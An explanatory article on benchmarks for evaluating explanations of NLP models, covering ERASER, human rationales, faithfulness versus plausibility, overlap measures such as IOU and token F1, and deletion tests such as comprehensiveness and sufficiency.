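# Benchmarks for evaluating explanations in natural language processing

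## What a benchmark for explanations measures

Natural language processing systems classify, translate, answer questions about and write text. Many can also give a reason for an output, and for those that can't, researchers can use a second program to supply one. A benchmark for explanations is a fixed set of tasks, data and measures for scoring how good these reasons are. Before such benchmarks existed, research groups mostly scored explanations on their own data with their own measures, which made methods hard to compare. To address this, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathered seven datasets under one set of measures.

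Suppose a classifier labels the film review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb and I left smiling" as "positive" with a probability of 0.94. Several quite different things could count as an explanation of that output.

The simplest explanation is a highlight, here the words "superb" and "smiling". A rationale is a part of the input that a person or a program has marked as the evidence. Attribution methods score every word's importance, for example +0.40 for "superb", +0.25 for "smiling" and −0.15 for "thin". Scores on single words can miss evidence that lies in the relation between two passages. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, about the Rodney King riots. The reader needs to see "the most populous county in the USA" linked to "Los Angeles County", and separate marks on "USA" and "California" do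 not show that link.

A concept-based explanation is expressed in terms of ideas that a person would name. For the review, one such explanation might be that bad acting would have lowered the probability of "positive" by 0.35, with everything else the same. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes local explanations like this one, which concern a single input, from global ones, which concern the concept's influence across the whole dataset.

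Explanations can also be written in prose. A free-text explanation is an ordinary sentence, such as "The review is positive because the writer admired the acting and enjoyed the film." A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, for example that the writer complained about the plot but strongly praised the acting and left happy, so the review is positive. A chain of thought could have influenced the answer, since it is part of the text from which the model computes the answer, whereas a sentence added after the answer could not. But as Sun points out, a coherent chain may still be a justification of an answer that other factors determined.

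Each of these explanations involves an explained model, the classifier whose output is being explained, and an explanation method, the procedure that produces the explanation. The method may be a separate algorithm or the explained model itself. A benchmark score measures the method as applied to a particular model, not how well the model classifies reviews. In the film-review part of ERASER, one classifier had the same task score of 0.970 with all four sources of word scores, including a random number generator.

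The choice of attribution method can greatly change the explanation. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to the language model BERT, using the same sentence about a film. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. Some of that spread may come from different definitions of importance, but a developer still couldn't tell from these scores whether actors' names were driving the output.

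When a model writes its own explanation, the benchmark measures how well that explanation matches the way the model reached its output. An explanation can also be produced in two stages. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), an attribution method scores the patient's data and a language model turns the scores into prose, so a mistake in the final text can come from either stage.

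### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark for explanations needs a task with inputs, an explained model, some explanations to score, an answer key or a test, a measure that turns the result into a number, and a check that the number means what its name suggests. The last part is the easiest to leave out. The table fills in all six for two benchmarks that use film reviews. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.)

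| Part | DeYoung and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task and inputs | Positive or negative; reviews of 774 tokens on average | Positive or negative; some reviews contain artificial tokens that settle the label |
| Explained model | A classifier built on BERT | BERT, or an older type of network called an LSTM |
| Explanations | Word scores from three attribution methods | Word scores from four families of attribution methods |
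| Answer key or test | Words that people marked; tests that delete words | The artificial tokens |
| Measure | Match with people's marks; change in the model's confidence | Share of the artificial tokens among the top-scoring words |
| Check | Agreement between annotators; comparison with random scores | Evidence that the model really does use the artificial tokens |

Two statistics turn up again and again in such checks. Cohen's kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

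κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators made the same decision, and p_e is the share expected if each had marked items at random, at their own usual rate. If two people each mark 10 words in a 100-word review and 5 of their marks coincide, they made the same decision on 90 words. Chance would give 82, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report an average κ of 0.712 between individual annotators and the majority vote.

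A correlation coefficient measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The two sets might be a benchmark's scores and people's ratings of the same explanations. Pearson's coefficient measures how well a straight line fits the relation, while Spearman's uses only the rankings, so the two can differ. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, a medical statistics paper, has an example in which one quantity always rises with the other but Pearson's coefficient is only 0.78.

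### Why there is usually no true explanation to copy

In an ordinary sentiment benchmark, the answer key comes from human readers. If they agree that a review is positive, "positive" is the right answer, because the question is about what readers take the review to mean. But the question of why a classifier output "positive" is about a computation inside the model. Researchers who have a copy of the model can repeat every step of that computation, but they have no agreed way to translate the steps into words or concepts, so they have no comparable answer key.

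Asking people to judge explanations does not solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation of it would not need the explanation. They also recommend against using the correct task labels in the evaluation, since a method has to explain a model's errors as well as its successes. If a classifier labels a sarcastic negative review "positive", a human annotator will mark the words that reveal the sarcasm, but an accurate explanation of the classifier's output will probably highlight other words.

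Benchmark builders therefore use substitutes. Some use human annotations as the answer key, but these show what evidence a person would cite, which is a related but different question. Others use no key and test the model's behaviour, for example by deleting the highlighted words. Toker and colleagues mention a weaker practice in earlier work, which is to check whether different methods agree. The "eastwood" case shows how little this check can establish, and even methods that agree perfectly could all share a flaw.

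Researchers can also test explanations by training a model so that the cause of its predictions is known. Bastings and colleagues took real reviews, inserted into each one of two tokens that occur nowhere else in the data, and labeled the review negative or positive according to its token. They added these reviews to the original dataset, making it 20% larger, and trained a model on the mixture. The model was at least 99.7% accurate on new texts that all contained such tokens. A model trained on the original data alone scored 50% on those texts, the same as guessing, so nothing else in them revealed the label. A correct attribution method should therefore rank the inserted token above all other words. Some of the most popular configurations of attribution methods did poorly on this test, even when the rule linking tokens to labels was simple.

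The set-up resembles how some classifiers behave on real text. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the prose when the text contains a rating such as "7 / 10". But the set-up achieves certainty by narrowing the question. A method that finds one decisive token may still do badly on a long review whose evidence is spread over twenty mild remarks.

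### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either one without the other.

An explanation can be plausible without reflecting how the model works. A text generator trained on thousands of human-written explanations of film reviews, given our review and the output "positive", will write that the critic loved the acting. People will find this plausible, but the generator learned what people tend to write about reviews, and nothing in its training tied its sentences to the workings of the classifier. The planted tokens provide an example of an accurate but implausible explanation. A highlight on a meaningless string such as "#1", with "superb" left unmarked, looks like a software fault to any reader, but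 it correctly shows what the model relied on.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a more extreme possibility for a system in which one component puts a model's internal state into words and another reconstructs the state from those words. The components could end up using a private code in which every word stands for some internal quantity. The reconstruction would then be accurate, but no person could understand the text.

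In everyday use, too, an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) considers models that receive input in another language and explain their own output in English. It hypothesizes that these explanations gain fluency but lose faithfulness to the cues in the original text.

Mistaking a convincing explanation for a faithful one can do real damage. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached the prediction. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

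They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and leaves things out, so one can always find an input on which it fails. They propose instead to assess how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might be good enough for film reviews but useless for question answering. On this view, a benchmark score means little unless one knows which model and task produced it.

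### Three levels of evaluation

Sun adds a third property, utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone reach a goal. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) discusses how to test for this earlier, and sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and what they do.

- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users on the real task. Doctors diagnose patients with the system's explanations to hand, and the researchers record whether they catch more errors. The proper comparison is with explanations that other people have written.
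- Human-grounded evaluation keeps the people and simplifies the task, so that laypeople can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and an explanation, or work out what change to the input would alter the output.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores some formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in tracks something they care about.

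Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A group that says its tool helps doctors ought to test it on doctors.

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large research database. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people, and 128 of those had run one, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because the count misses papers that ran a study without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had tested with users. Of the 128 papers that had run an evaluation with people, 13 did not report how many took part.

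Of the three levels, evaluation on the real task seems to be the best test of whether explanations are useful, but it can't show whether they are faithful to the model. In a thought experiment by Jacovi and Goldberg, a tool highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve. The tool would pass an application-grounded test even though every highlight was false as an account of the model. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself, which in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme happens at the level without people.

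### Why the task and the reader matter

In a short film review, the evidence for the label is usually a handful of words, but the amount of evidence needed varies even among short texts. Bastings and colleagues note that one toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, whereas a film review's label depends on which sentiment dominates. A single highlighted phrase may therefore be enough to justify labelling a comment toxic, but not to justify a film review's label.

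One of the ERASER datasets consists of full reports of randomised trials, averaging 4,761 tokens. The task is to infer whether a treatment significantly raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome compared with an alternative. The answer may rest on one row of a results table, where a number can't be interpreted without its column heading and comparison group. DeYoung and colleagues had medical doctors mark the evidence in these reports, whereas crowd workers can mark the praise in a film review.

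Sometimes the evidence is not in the text. The dementia study works with tables and biomarkers (measurable signs of disease), and some of the statements it checks are about the value of obtaining data missing from the patient's record. A highlight cannot express "a scan would have changed this prognosis", because the record contains no scan to highlight.

How good an explanation is also depends on who reads it and how much time they have. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect domain experts to accept, or even prefer, a larger and more elaborate explanation that confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may care mainly about whether the decision was made ethically. A nurse at a bedside has only moments to understand an explanation, but a scientist looking for patterns in a large dataset may have days.

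The same output can call for different explanations. Suppose a system recommends against an operation. The patient wants to know which of their results counted against it and whether any of them could change. A lawyer who suspects discrimination wants to know whether the patient's age or sex affected the recommendation, and whether the same happens across thousands of other patients. That last question is global, so an explanation of a single case can't answer it. If a benchmark used one of these explanations as its only answer key, it would score the other poorly. This is one reason benchmarks in medicine and law use criteria from experts.

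## Comparing explanations with ones made by people

The oldest way to score explanations is to compare them with reasons given by people. Annotators mark the evidence in a text or write a sentence about it, and an explanation method does well if its output resembles theirs. These marks were first used as training data. In 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko asked annotators to highlight the passages that supported their labels, and the highlights helped them train a better sentiment classifier. By 2019, enough datasets included such highlights for DeYoung and colleagues to combine seven of them in ERASER, which they modeled on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular collections of language-understanding tasks.

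### ERASER's seven datasets

The texts range from pairs of short sentences to full clinical trial reports. In the table, κ is Cohen's kappa for the marked words, and the last column gives the number of texts used to calculate it.

| Dataset | Task | Examples | Average tokens | κ | Texts behind κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Effect of a treatment in a trial report | 9,889 | 4,761 | none | none |
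| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles | 10,661 | 3,583 | 0.618 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | Positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 0.712 | 96 |
| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,190 | 327 | 0.854 | 24 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,091 | 303 | 0.728 | 99 |
| CoS-E | Multiple-choice commonsense questions | 10,917 | 28 | 0.619 | 100 |
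| e-SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 568,939 | 16 | 0.743 | 9,807 |

What the annotators marked depended on the task. In FEVER they marked whole sentences, and DeYoung and colleagues dropped the claims labeled "not enough info", which leave an annotator nothing to mark. In film reviews they marked short phrases. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, notes that the MultiRC team collected its marks for another purpose, which was to check that every question needed more than one sentence to answer.

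Each example in *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The task is to decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The rules for marking words depended on the label. If the premise implied the hypothesis, annotators had to mark at least one word in the premise. For a contradiction, they had to mark at least one word in each sentence. For neutral pairs, they could mark words only in the hypothesis, a rule meant to stop them from confusing the two sentences.

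Some of the older datasets had only part of the evidence marked, so DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark it more fully in some of the test data. Two fluent English speakers marked film reviews, taking about five minutes per review. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, at about 31 minutes and 13 dollars per report.

### Measuring the overlap

An exact match between a method's marks and a person's would be too strict a test, since one extra word would ruin it. ERASER therefore gives credit for partial overlap. If p is a run of words that the method marks and h is a run that a person marks, their intersection-over-union is

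IOU(p, h) = |p ∩ h| / |p ∪ h|

that is, the number of words in both divided by the number in either. The method's span counts as a match if its IOU with some human span is above 0.5. Precision P is then the share of the method's spans that match, recall R is the share of the human spans that it finds, and IOU F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). Token F1 applies the same formula to single words and needs no threshold.

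For example, in the ten-word sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", labeled "positive", a person might mark the last four words, "acting is truly superb".

| The method marks | Highest IOU | IOU F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "truly superb" | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "is truly superb" | 3/4 = 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "thin" and "is truly superb" | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

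The word "is" adds nothing to the explanation, yet it moves IOU F1 from 0 to 1. Token F1 changes much less.

ERASER scores attribution methods by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Suppose a method ranks our words "superb", "thin", "truly", "acting", "plot", "is" (the one after "acting"), and then the rest. As we go down the list, precision is 1/1 at "superb", 2/3 at "truly", 3/4 at "acting" and 4/6 at "is". The average of these four values, 0.77, is a standard estimate of the area.

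A perfect ranking has an AUPRC of 1, but the score of a random ranking depends on the dataset, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without this baseline. In a long text, random scores give an area close to the share of words that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues report 0.014 for random scores on the trial reports and 0.594 on CoS-E. They compared these with three attribution methods. One uses the network's attention weights, which control how it combines information from different words. Another uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The third, LIME, removes words at random many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. On CoS-E, gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544) both scored below random, while attention scored 0.606. Attention scored lower on the trial reports, at 0.506, but this was about 36 times the random score.

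### Why scores swing between tasks

ERASER's first results also include models that select a passage and then predict the label from that passage alone. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline, for example, trains one copy of BERT to select the passage and another to predict the label. Its token F1 was 0.812 on FEVER, 0.468 on the trial reports, 0.145 on film reviews and 0.134 on BoolQ.

Much of this swing probably arises because the pipeline selects a single sentence on most of the datasets, while the marked passages vary in length. In FEVER, the average sentence has about 27 tokens and the average marked passage about 31, so one well-chosen sentence can cover nearly all the evidence. In BoolQ, sentences average about 20 tokens and marked passages about 110, so even a perfectly chosen sentence of average length would have a token F1 of 2 × 20 / (20 + 110), or 0.31. The pipeline also had to choose from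 about 175 sentences in BoolQ, compared with 12 in FEVER, and it was much worse at answering BoolQ's questions.

Film reviews have the opposite mismatch, since people marked phrases of about seven tokens. *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) converted these marks to whole sentences and scored the same kind of pipeline sentence by sentence. The pipeline's F1 on film reviews was 0.717.

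The two overlap measures can rank models differently, even on the same reviews. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that can select any words, trained once with human marks and once without. The version trained without them had a higher token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but a lower IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124). It may have picked many of the right words in fragments too short to count as matches.

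### How good is the answer key?

By the usual conventions, kappas of 0.62 to 0.85 indicate substantial agreement or better. But the highest, for FEVER, is based on 24 texts, which members of the ERASER team marked themselves and compared with the existing rationales. The trial reports have no kappa because only one expert marked each report. DeYoung and colleagues expected experts to agree but did not test this. For BoolQ, film reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which tends to raise kappa because an annotator's own marks count toward the majority.

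Kappa also can't show whether the annotators marked the right amount. A rationale can be enough to justify the decision without including all the evidence. (DeYoung and colleagues call a rationale comprehensive if it includes all the evidence. This differs from ERASER's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which test how the model's confidence changes when it sees only part of the text.) Suppose a review contains "great" three times, and a person marks one instance while a method marks all three. The method's precision is 1/3 and its token F1 is 0.5, although it made no mistake.

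Partial human marks can cover much less text than exhaustive ones. In ERASER's validation data, the original marks covered 7.5% of the text of film reviews, while exhaustive marks on a smaller set covered 19.1%. For trial reports, the figures were 1.4% and 4.5%. Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that partial marks cannot fairly score a method that has to find all the evidence. Researchers also disagree about which datasets have complete marks. DeYoung and colleagues treat e-SNLI as roughly complete, but Wiegreffe and Marasović disagree because its annotators could not mark the premise of a neutral pair.

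Sometimes the same decision has several complete justifications. For example, one FEVER claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the text states that she married four times, and another says that three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence is enough to support the claim. Because of cases like this, Glockner and colleagues score a method against whichever human rationale is closest to its own. In contrast, a reader needs two sentences to answer a MultiRC question about lightning. The first mentions the discharge of electrons, and the next says that this is what we see as lightning.

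Highlighting words in the input cannot explain some labels. One neutral pair in e-SNLI has the premise "A shirtless man wearing white shorts" and the hypothesis that a man in white shorts is running on the sidewalk. The pair is neutral because the premise does not mention running or a sidewalk, and annotators cannot highlight words that are not there. Wiegreffe and Marasović find the same problem with comments labeled as containing no personal attack, and they recommend checking whether highlighting can explain a label before collecting highlights for it.

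### What happens when the annotators or instructions change

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) collected new marks for 100 CoS-E questions and 100 short film-review sentences. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that shows what share of a worker's past tasks employers approved, and first varied the approval rate they required. When they admitted workers with rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no marks, although the instructions warned that such work would be rejected. With a threshold of 95%, the figure was about 1.7%. Even then, some workers marked only the first word, or marked words such as "the" apparently at random.

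The next experiments used reliable workers picked by hand and varied the instructions. When asked for words whose removal would lower the reader's confidence in the label, workers marked 21% of the words in the film sentences. With other wordings and worked examples, they marked between 29% and 45%. The removal instruction also produced the best agreement between workers on these sentences, and showing them examples did not improve agreement. Most of the agreement results did not hold for CoS-E, where the texts are shorter and workers agreed more easily.

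The wording of the instructions could also change which attribution method scored highest. For each film sentence, Chiang and Lee took the highest kappa between a method and any of the sentence's three annotators, then averaged these values across sentences. Integrated Gradient scored between 0.34 and 0.47 depending on the instructions, while plain gradients stayed between 0.39 and 0.42. Integrated Gradient was the best of the five methods tested with the removal instruction, but plain gradients scored higher than it, 0.41 to 0.34, when annotators saw examples with long highlighted phrases.

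Users of ERASER can't easily correct for such effects because, by Chiang and Lee's count, none of its seven datasets documents both the annotators' qualifications and the detailed instructions they were given. Three document only the qualifications, and four document only the instructions.

### HateXplain and newer sets of marks

In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) applied ERASER's measures to a more contested task, detecting hate speech. They collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab, and three annotators labeled each one as hateful, offensive or normal. Agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The three annotators chose three different labels for 919 posts, which the team left out of its analysis. For posts that the majority considered hateful or offensive, two or three people also marked the words that justified the label, about 5.5 words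 per post on average.

The most accurate classifier was a version of BERT whose training also pushed its attention weights toward the human marks. It had an accuracy of 0.698, and the token F1 of its attention weights was 0.411. A smaller network with the same kind of training had an accuracy of only 0.629, but its explanations were closer to people's, with a token F1 of 0.506. That score is hard to interpret because the same kind of human marks was used to train the network and to score it. The training also did not always help, since BERT had a higher token F1 without it, at 0.497.

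A rationale can't be better than the label it supports. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a new classifier disagreed with HateXplain's label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with experience in the field reviewed these disagreements and considered 335 of the labels problematic. For example, some posts labeled normal contained derogatory language about a group. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, their count doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset. But even if half of their judgments were wrong, the problem would be serious. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026).

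Researchers also have to decide how to combine different annotators' marks. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) uses two versions of HateXplain, one with every word any annotator marked and one with only the words all of them marked. Suppose one person marks "truly superb", another marks "acting" and "superb", and a third marks only "superb". A method that marks only "superb" has a token F1 of 1 against the word all three marked and 0.5 against all the words any of them marked.

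The same study creates new test sets from older ones without asking annotators for reasons. In one task, a model predicts whether a sentence contains a person's name, and the rationale is the name itself, which earlier annotators had tagged. This avoids most of the vagueness about what counts as important, but only for tasks where the definition of the label determines the evidence.

Some newer work combines overlap scores with a direct test with people. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) covers tweets with both text and images. It compares the selected words with those marked by people. In a second test, evaluators see the selected words or image regions and name the category. This test does not penalise a method for choosing different but equally good evidence. It is small, though, with two sets of ten text and ten image rationales.

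### Written explanations as the answer key

A written explanation can give a reason that is missing from the text, which highlights can't do. Camburu and colleagues asked their annotators to write an explanation after marking the words, one for each training pair and three for each validation and test pair. They rejected copies of the premise or hypothesis and had new explanations written for the 11% that followed an empty template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". When they graded 1,000 explanations by hand, the error rate was 9.62%. It reached 19.55% where the premise implied the hypothesis, partly because annotators often gave only one of several necessary reasons. *NILE* (2020) filters the training set further by dropping examples whose explanation repeats the whole premise or hypothesis, which leaves about 532,000.

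Quality control was weaker in CoS-E. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) collected one explanation of at least four words per question, and they acknowledge that many were still noisy after their checks. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that 529 different questions, almost 5% of the larger version of the dataset, had the same explanation, "rivers flow trough valleys", probably written by one person.

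ECQA and CoS-E are two sets of explanations written by people for the same commonsense questions. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) compares them on 120 questions. Annotators judged that 85.8% of the ECQA explanations added background knowledge that helped answer the question, but only 30.0% of the CoS-E explanations did. A method's explanations could therefore closely match those in CoS-E and still be of little use to a reader.

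Scoring a written explanation automatically is harder than comparing highlights. The usual measures come from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU checks how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that occur in the reference, and B is a penalty for candidates that are too short. The ROUGE measures focus on how much of the reference the candidate recovers. The simplest, ROUGE-1, counts single words, and researchers often report it as an F1 score.

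One e-SNLI pair has an adult holding a stick in the premise and walking away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The human explanation of the contradiction is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Here is how two other explanations would score against it:

| Explanation | Correct? | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone carrying a stick has something in their hands." | Yes | 0.30 | 0 |
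| "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is empty-handed." | No | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The correct explanation has a BLEU score of 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. The other explanation scores very well, even though leaving out "not" reverses its conclusion. BERTScore compares words using vectors that a language model computes for them, so it would give some credit for the similarity between "carrying" and "holds". It would probably still rate the second explanation highly, since almost every word has an exact counterpart in the reference. More references help with paraphrases but not with a missing "not". Only tests against human ratings can show how far any of these scores can be trusted.

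Camburu and colleagues found that BLEU barely distinguished their model's explanations from human ones. On BLEU's 0-to-100 scale, the third human explanation of each test pair scored 22.51 when compared with the first two, and their model scored 22.40. But when they read the model's explanations for 80 pairs that it had labeled correctly, only 34.68% were right. They decided that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human grading. BLEU did rank their three main models in the right order, but it did not show how far the models were from human quality. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) reports that papers using e-SNLI typically compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand instead.

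Some recent work has raters judge how closely explanations resemble human ones. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) had 26 graduate students write explanations connecting two given pieces of a situation, such as an image and a surprising outcome. Raters then judged how closely machine-generated explanations, and human ones improved by a language model, resembled human reasoning. This handles paraphrases much better than counting shared words, but it still measures only similarity to what a person would write.

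### Does it matter whether people would give the same reasons?

The main objection to all these answer keys is that they test plausibility, not faithfulness. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, points out that using them to judge a model's explanations assumes that a model with the right answer reached it for the reasons people would give. The classifiers trained on planted tokens show how badly wrong this assumption can be. A model may also match people's marks and still get the answer wrong, as BERT did on one of the posts that Mathew and colleagues discuss.

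ERASER's own results support this. On film reviews, attention matched people's marks best, but LIME did best when DeYoung and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the change in the model's confidence. The human marks may also score poorly on such tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) finds that an explanation's resemblance to them does not guarantee a good faithfulness score, even though researchers use them as the gold standard.

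Users do not always need faithfulness. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) notes that resemblance to human rationales may be desirable in itself, depending on the use, even if it does not quite fit the network's reasoning. Fact-checking is the clearest case. A reader who wants to know whether Joan Crawford married four times needs the sentence that settles it, and can check the claim against that sentence however the system found it. The evidence marked in FEVER is a sensible answer key for this purpose. The score then measures how well the system finds evidence, and presenting it as a measure of how well the system explains itself would be misleading.

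The two aims overlap more in systems where one model selects a passage and a second predicts the label from that passage alone, since the passage limits what the second model can use. But as Glockner and colleagues point out, a model may not rely on everything in the sentence it selects, and it can solve some examples from the claim or question alone. They therefore count how often a system gets both the label and the evidence right. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline labeled 87.8% of FEVER claims correctly, and for 78.1% it also found a complete rationale. On MultiRC it judged 65.0% of the answers correctly but never found a complete rationale, because it selects only one sentence and every question needs at least two.

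## Deleting words to test whether the model relied on them

A more direct test of whether a model used the highlighted words is to change the text and see how the output changes. If the classifier labeled our film review "positive" because of "superb" and "smiling", deleting those two words should lower its confidence in that label, while deleting everything else should leave its confidence high. DeYoung and colleagues based ERASER's two measures of faithfulness on these expectations, and researchers still use both on large language models.

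### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label when it has the whole text x. If r is the rationale and x∖r is the text without it, then

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

All the probabilities are for the label the model predicts from the whole text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence after removing the rationale, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, so lower is better. A negative score means the model became more confident with less text.

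The two measures detect different faults. If a method highlights only one of three instances of "great", that word may be enough for the model to predict "positive", which gives a good sufficiency score. But deleting it leaves the other two in place, so comprehensiveness will be close to zero. In a review that calls a film "not bad", deleting "not" may reverse the prediction, even though a model would not predict "positive" from "not" alone.

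To test an attribution method, an evaluator has to decide how many of the top-scoring words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues used the average number of words that people had marked in each dataset. To avoid depending on a single cut-off, they also tested the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. The table shows the calculation for an invented 100-word review that a model labels "positive" with a probability of 0.94.

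| Top words | Confidence without them | Drop | Confidence with only them | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.95 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| Average | | 0.30 | | 0.11 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.11. (ERASER's printed formula has six terms instead of five, apparently because it includes a step with no words selected. That would lower comprehensiveness to 0.25.)

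Later papers change these definitions while keeping the names. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which would turn 0.11 into −0.11. Sun counts how often the predicted label stays the same when only the top words remain, so higher is also better. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) keeps ERASER's use of confidence but averages over the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. This will usually raise comprehensiveness, because it leaves out the smallest deletions.

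ERASER's results on MultiRC show the same split between human marks and deletion tests as its film-review results, with a larger difference in comprehensiveness.

| Source of word scores | Match with human marks (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradients | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

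Of the three methods, attention best matched the words people had marked, but deleting its top words lowered the model's confidence barely more than deleting random words. LIME matched people's marks worst, but deleting its top words lowered confidence about six times as much as deleting attention's. The model was on average more confident when given only LIME's top words than when given the whole passage.

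LIME has an advantage here because its scores, like the test's, come from removing words. If a model's behaviour on incomplete texts is a poor guide to its behaviour on complete ones, both sets of scores will be wrong, probably in the same direction.

Random scores are a useful baseline here, as they are for AUPRC. On e-SNLI, sufficiency was 0.487 for words picked at random and 0.583 for the words with the highest attention. Lower is better, so the high-attention words preserved the model's confidence less well.

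### What a drop in confidence means

Without "superb" and "smiling", our review reads "The plot is thin, but the acting is and I left". The training data probably contained nothing like this. The classifier's confidence might fall because it has lost the evidence, or because the text is now broken. Researchers call the second problem distribution shift, and *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) made it a central objection to deletion tests.

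Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think the objection needs a better argument. They point out that, for a particular trained model, removing the words undoubtedly caused the drop. The problem is that people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from its training data. But if those data contain no texts with words deleted, the model's response to such texts depends heavily on chance, such as the random numbers it started training with.

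Their example is a classifier trained on single words. An evaluator measures a word's importance by replacing it with a mask token, a special symbol that never occurs in the training data. Suppose the model gives "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and happens to give the mask token 0.90. The importance of "superb" is then only 0.05. After another training run with a different random start, the mask token might get 0.20, which would make the importance 0.75 even though both models learned the same thing about "superb".

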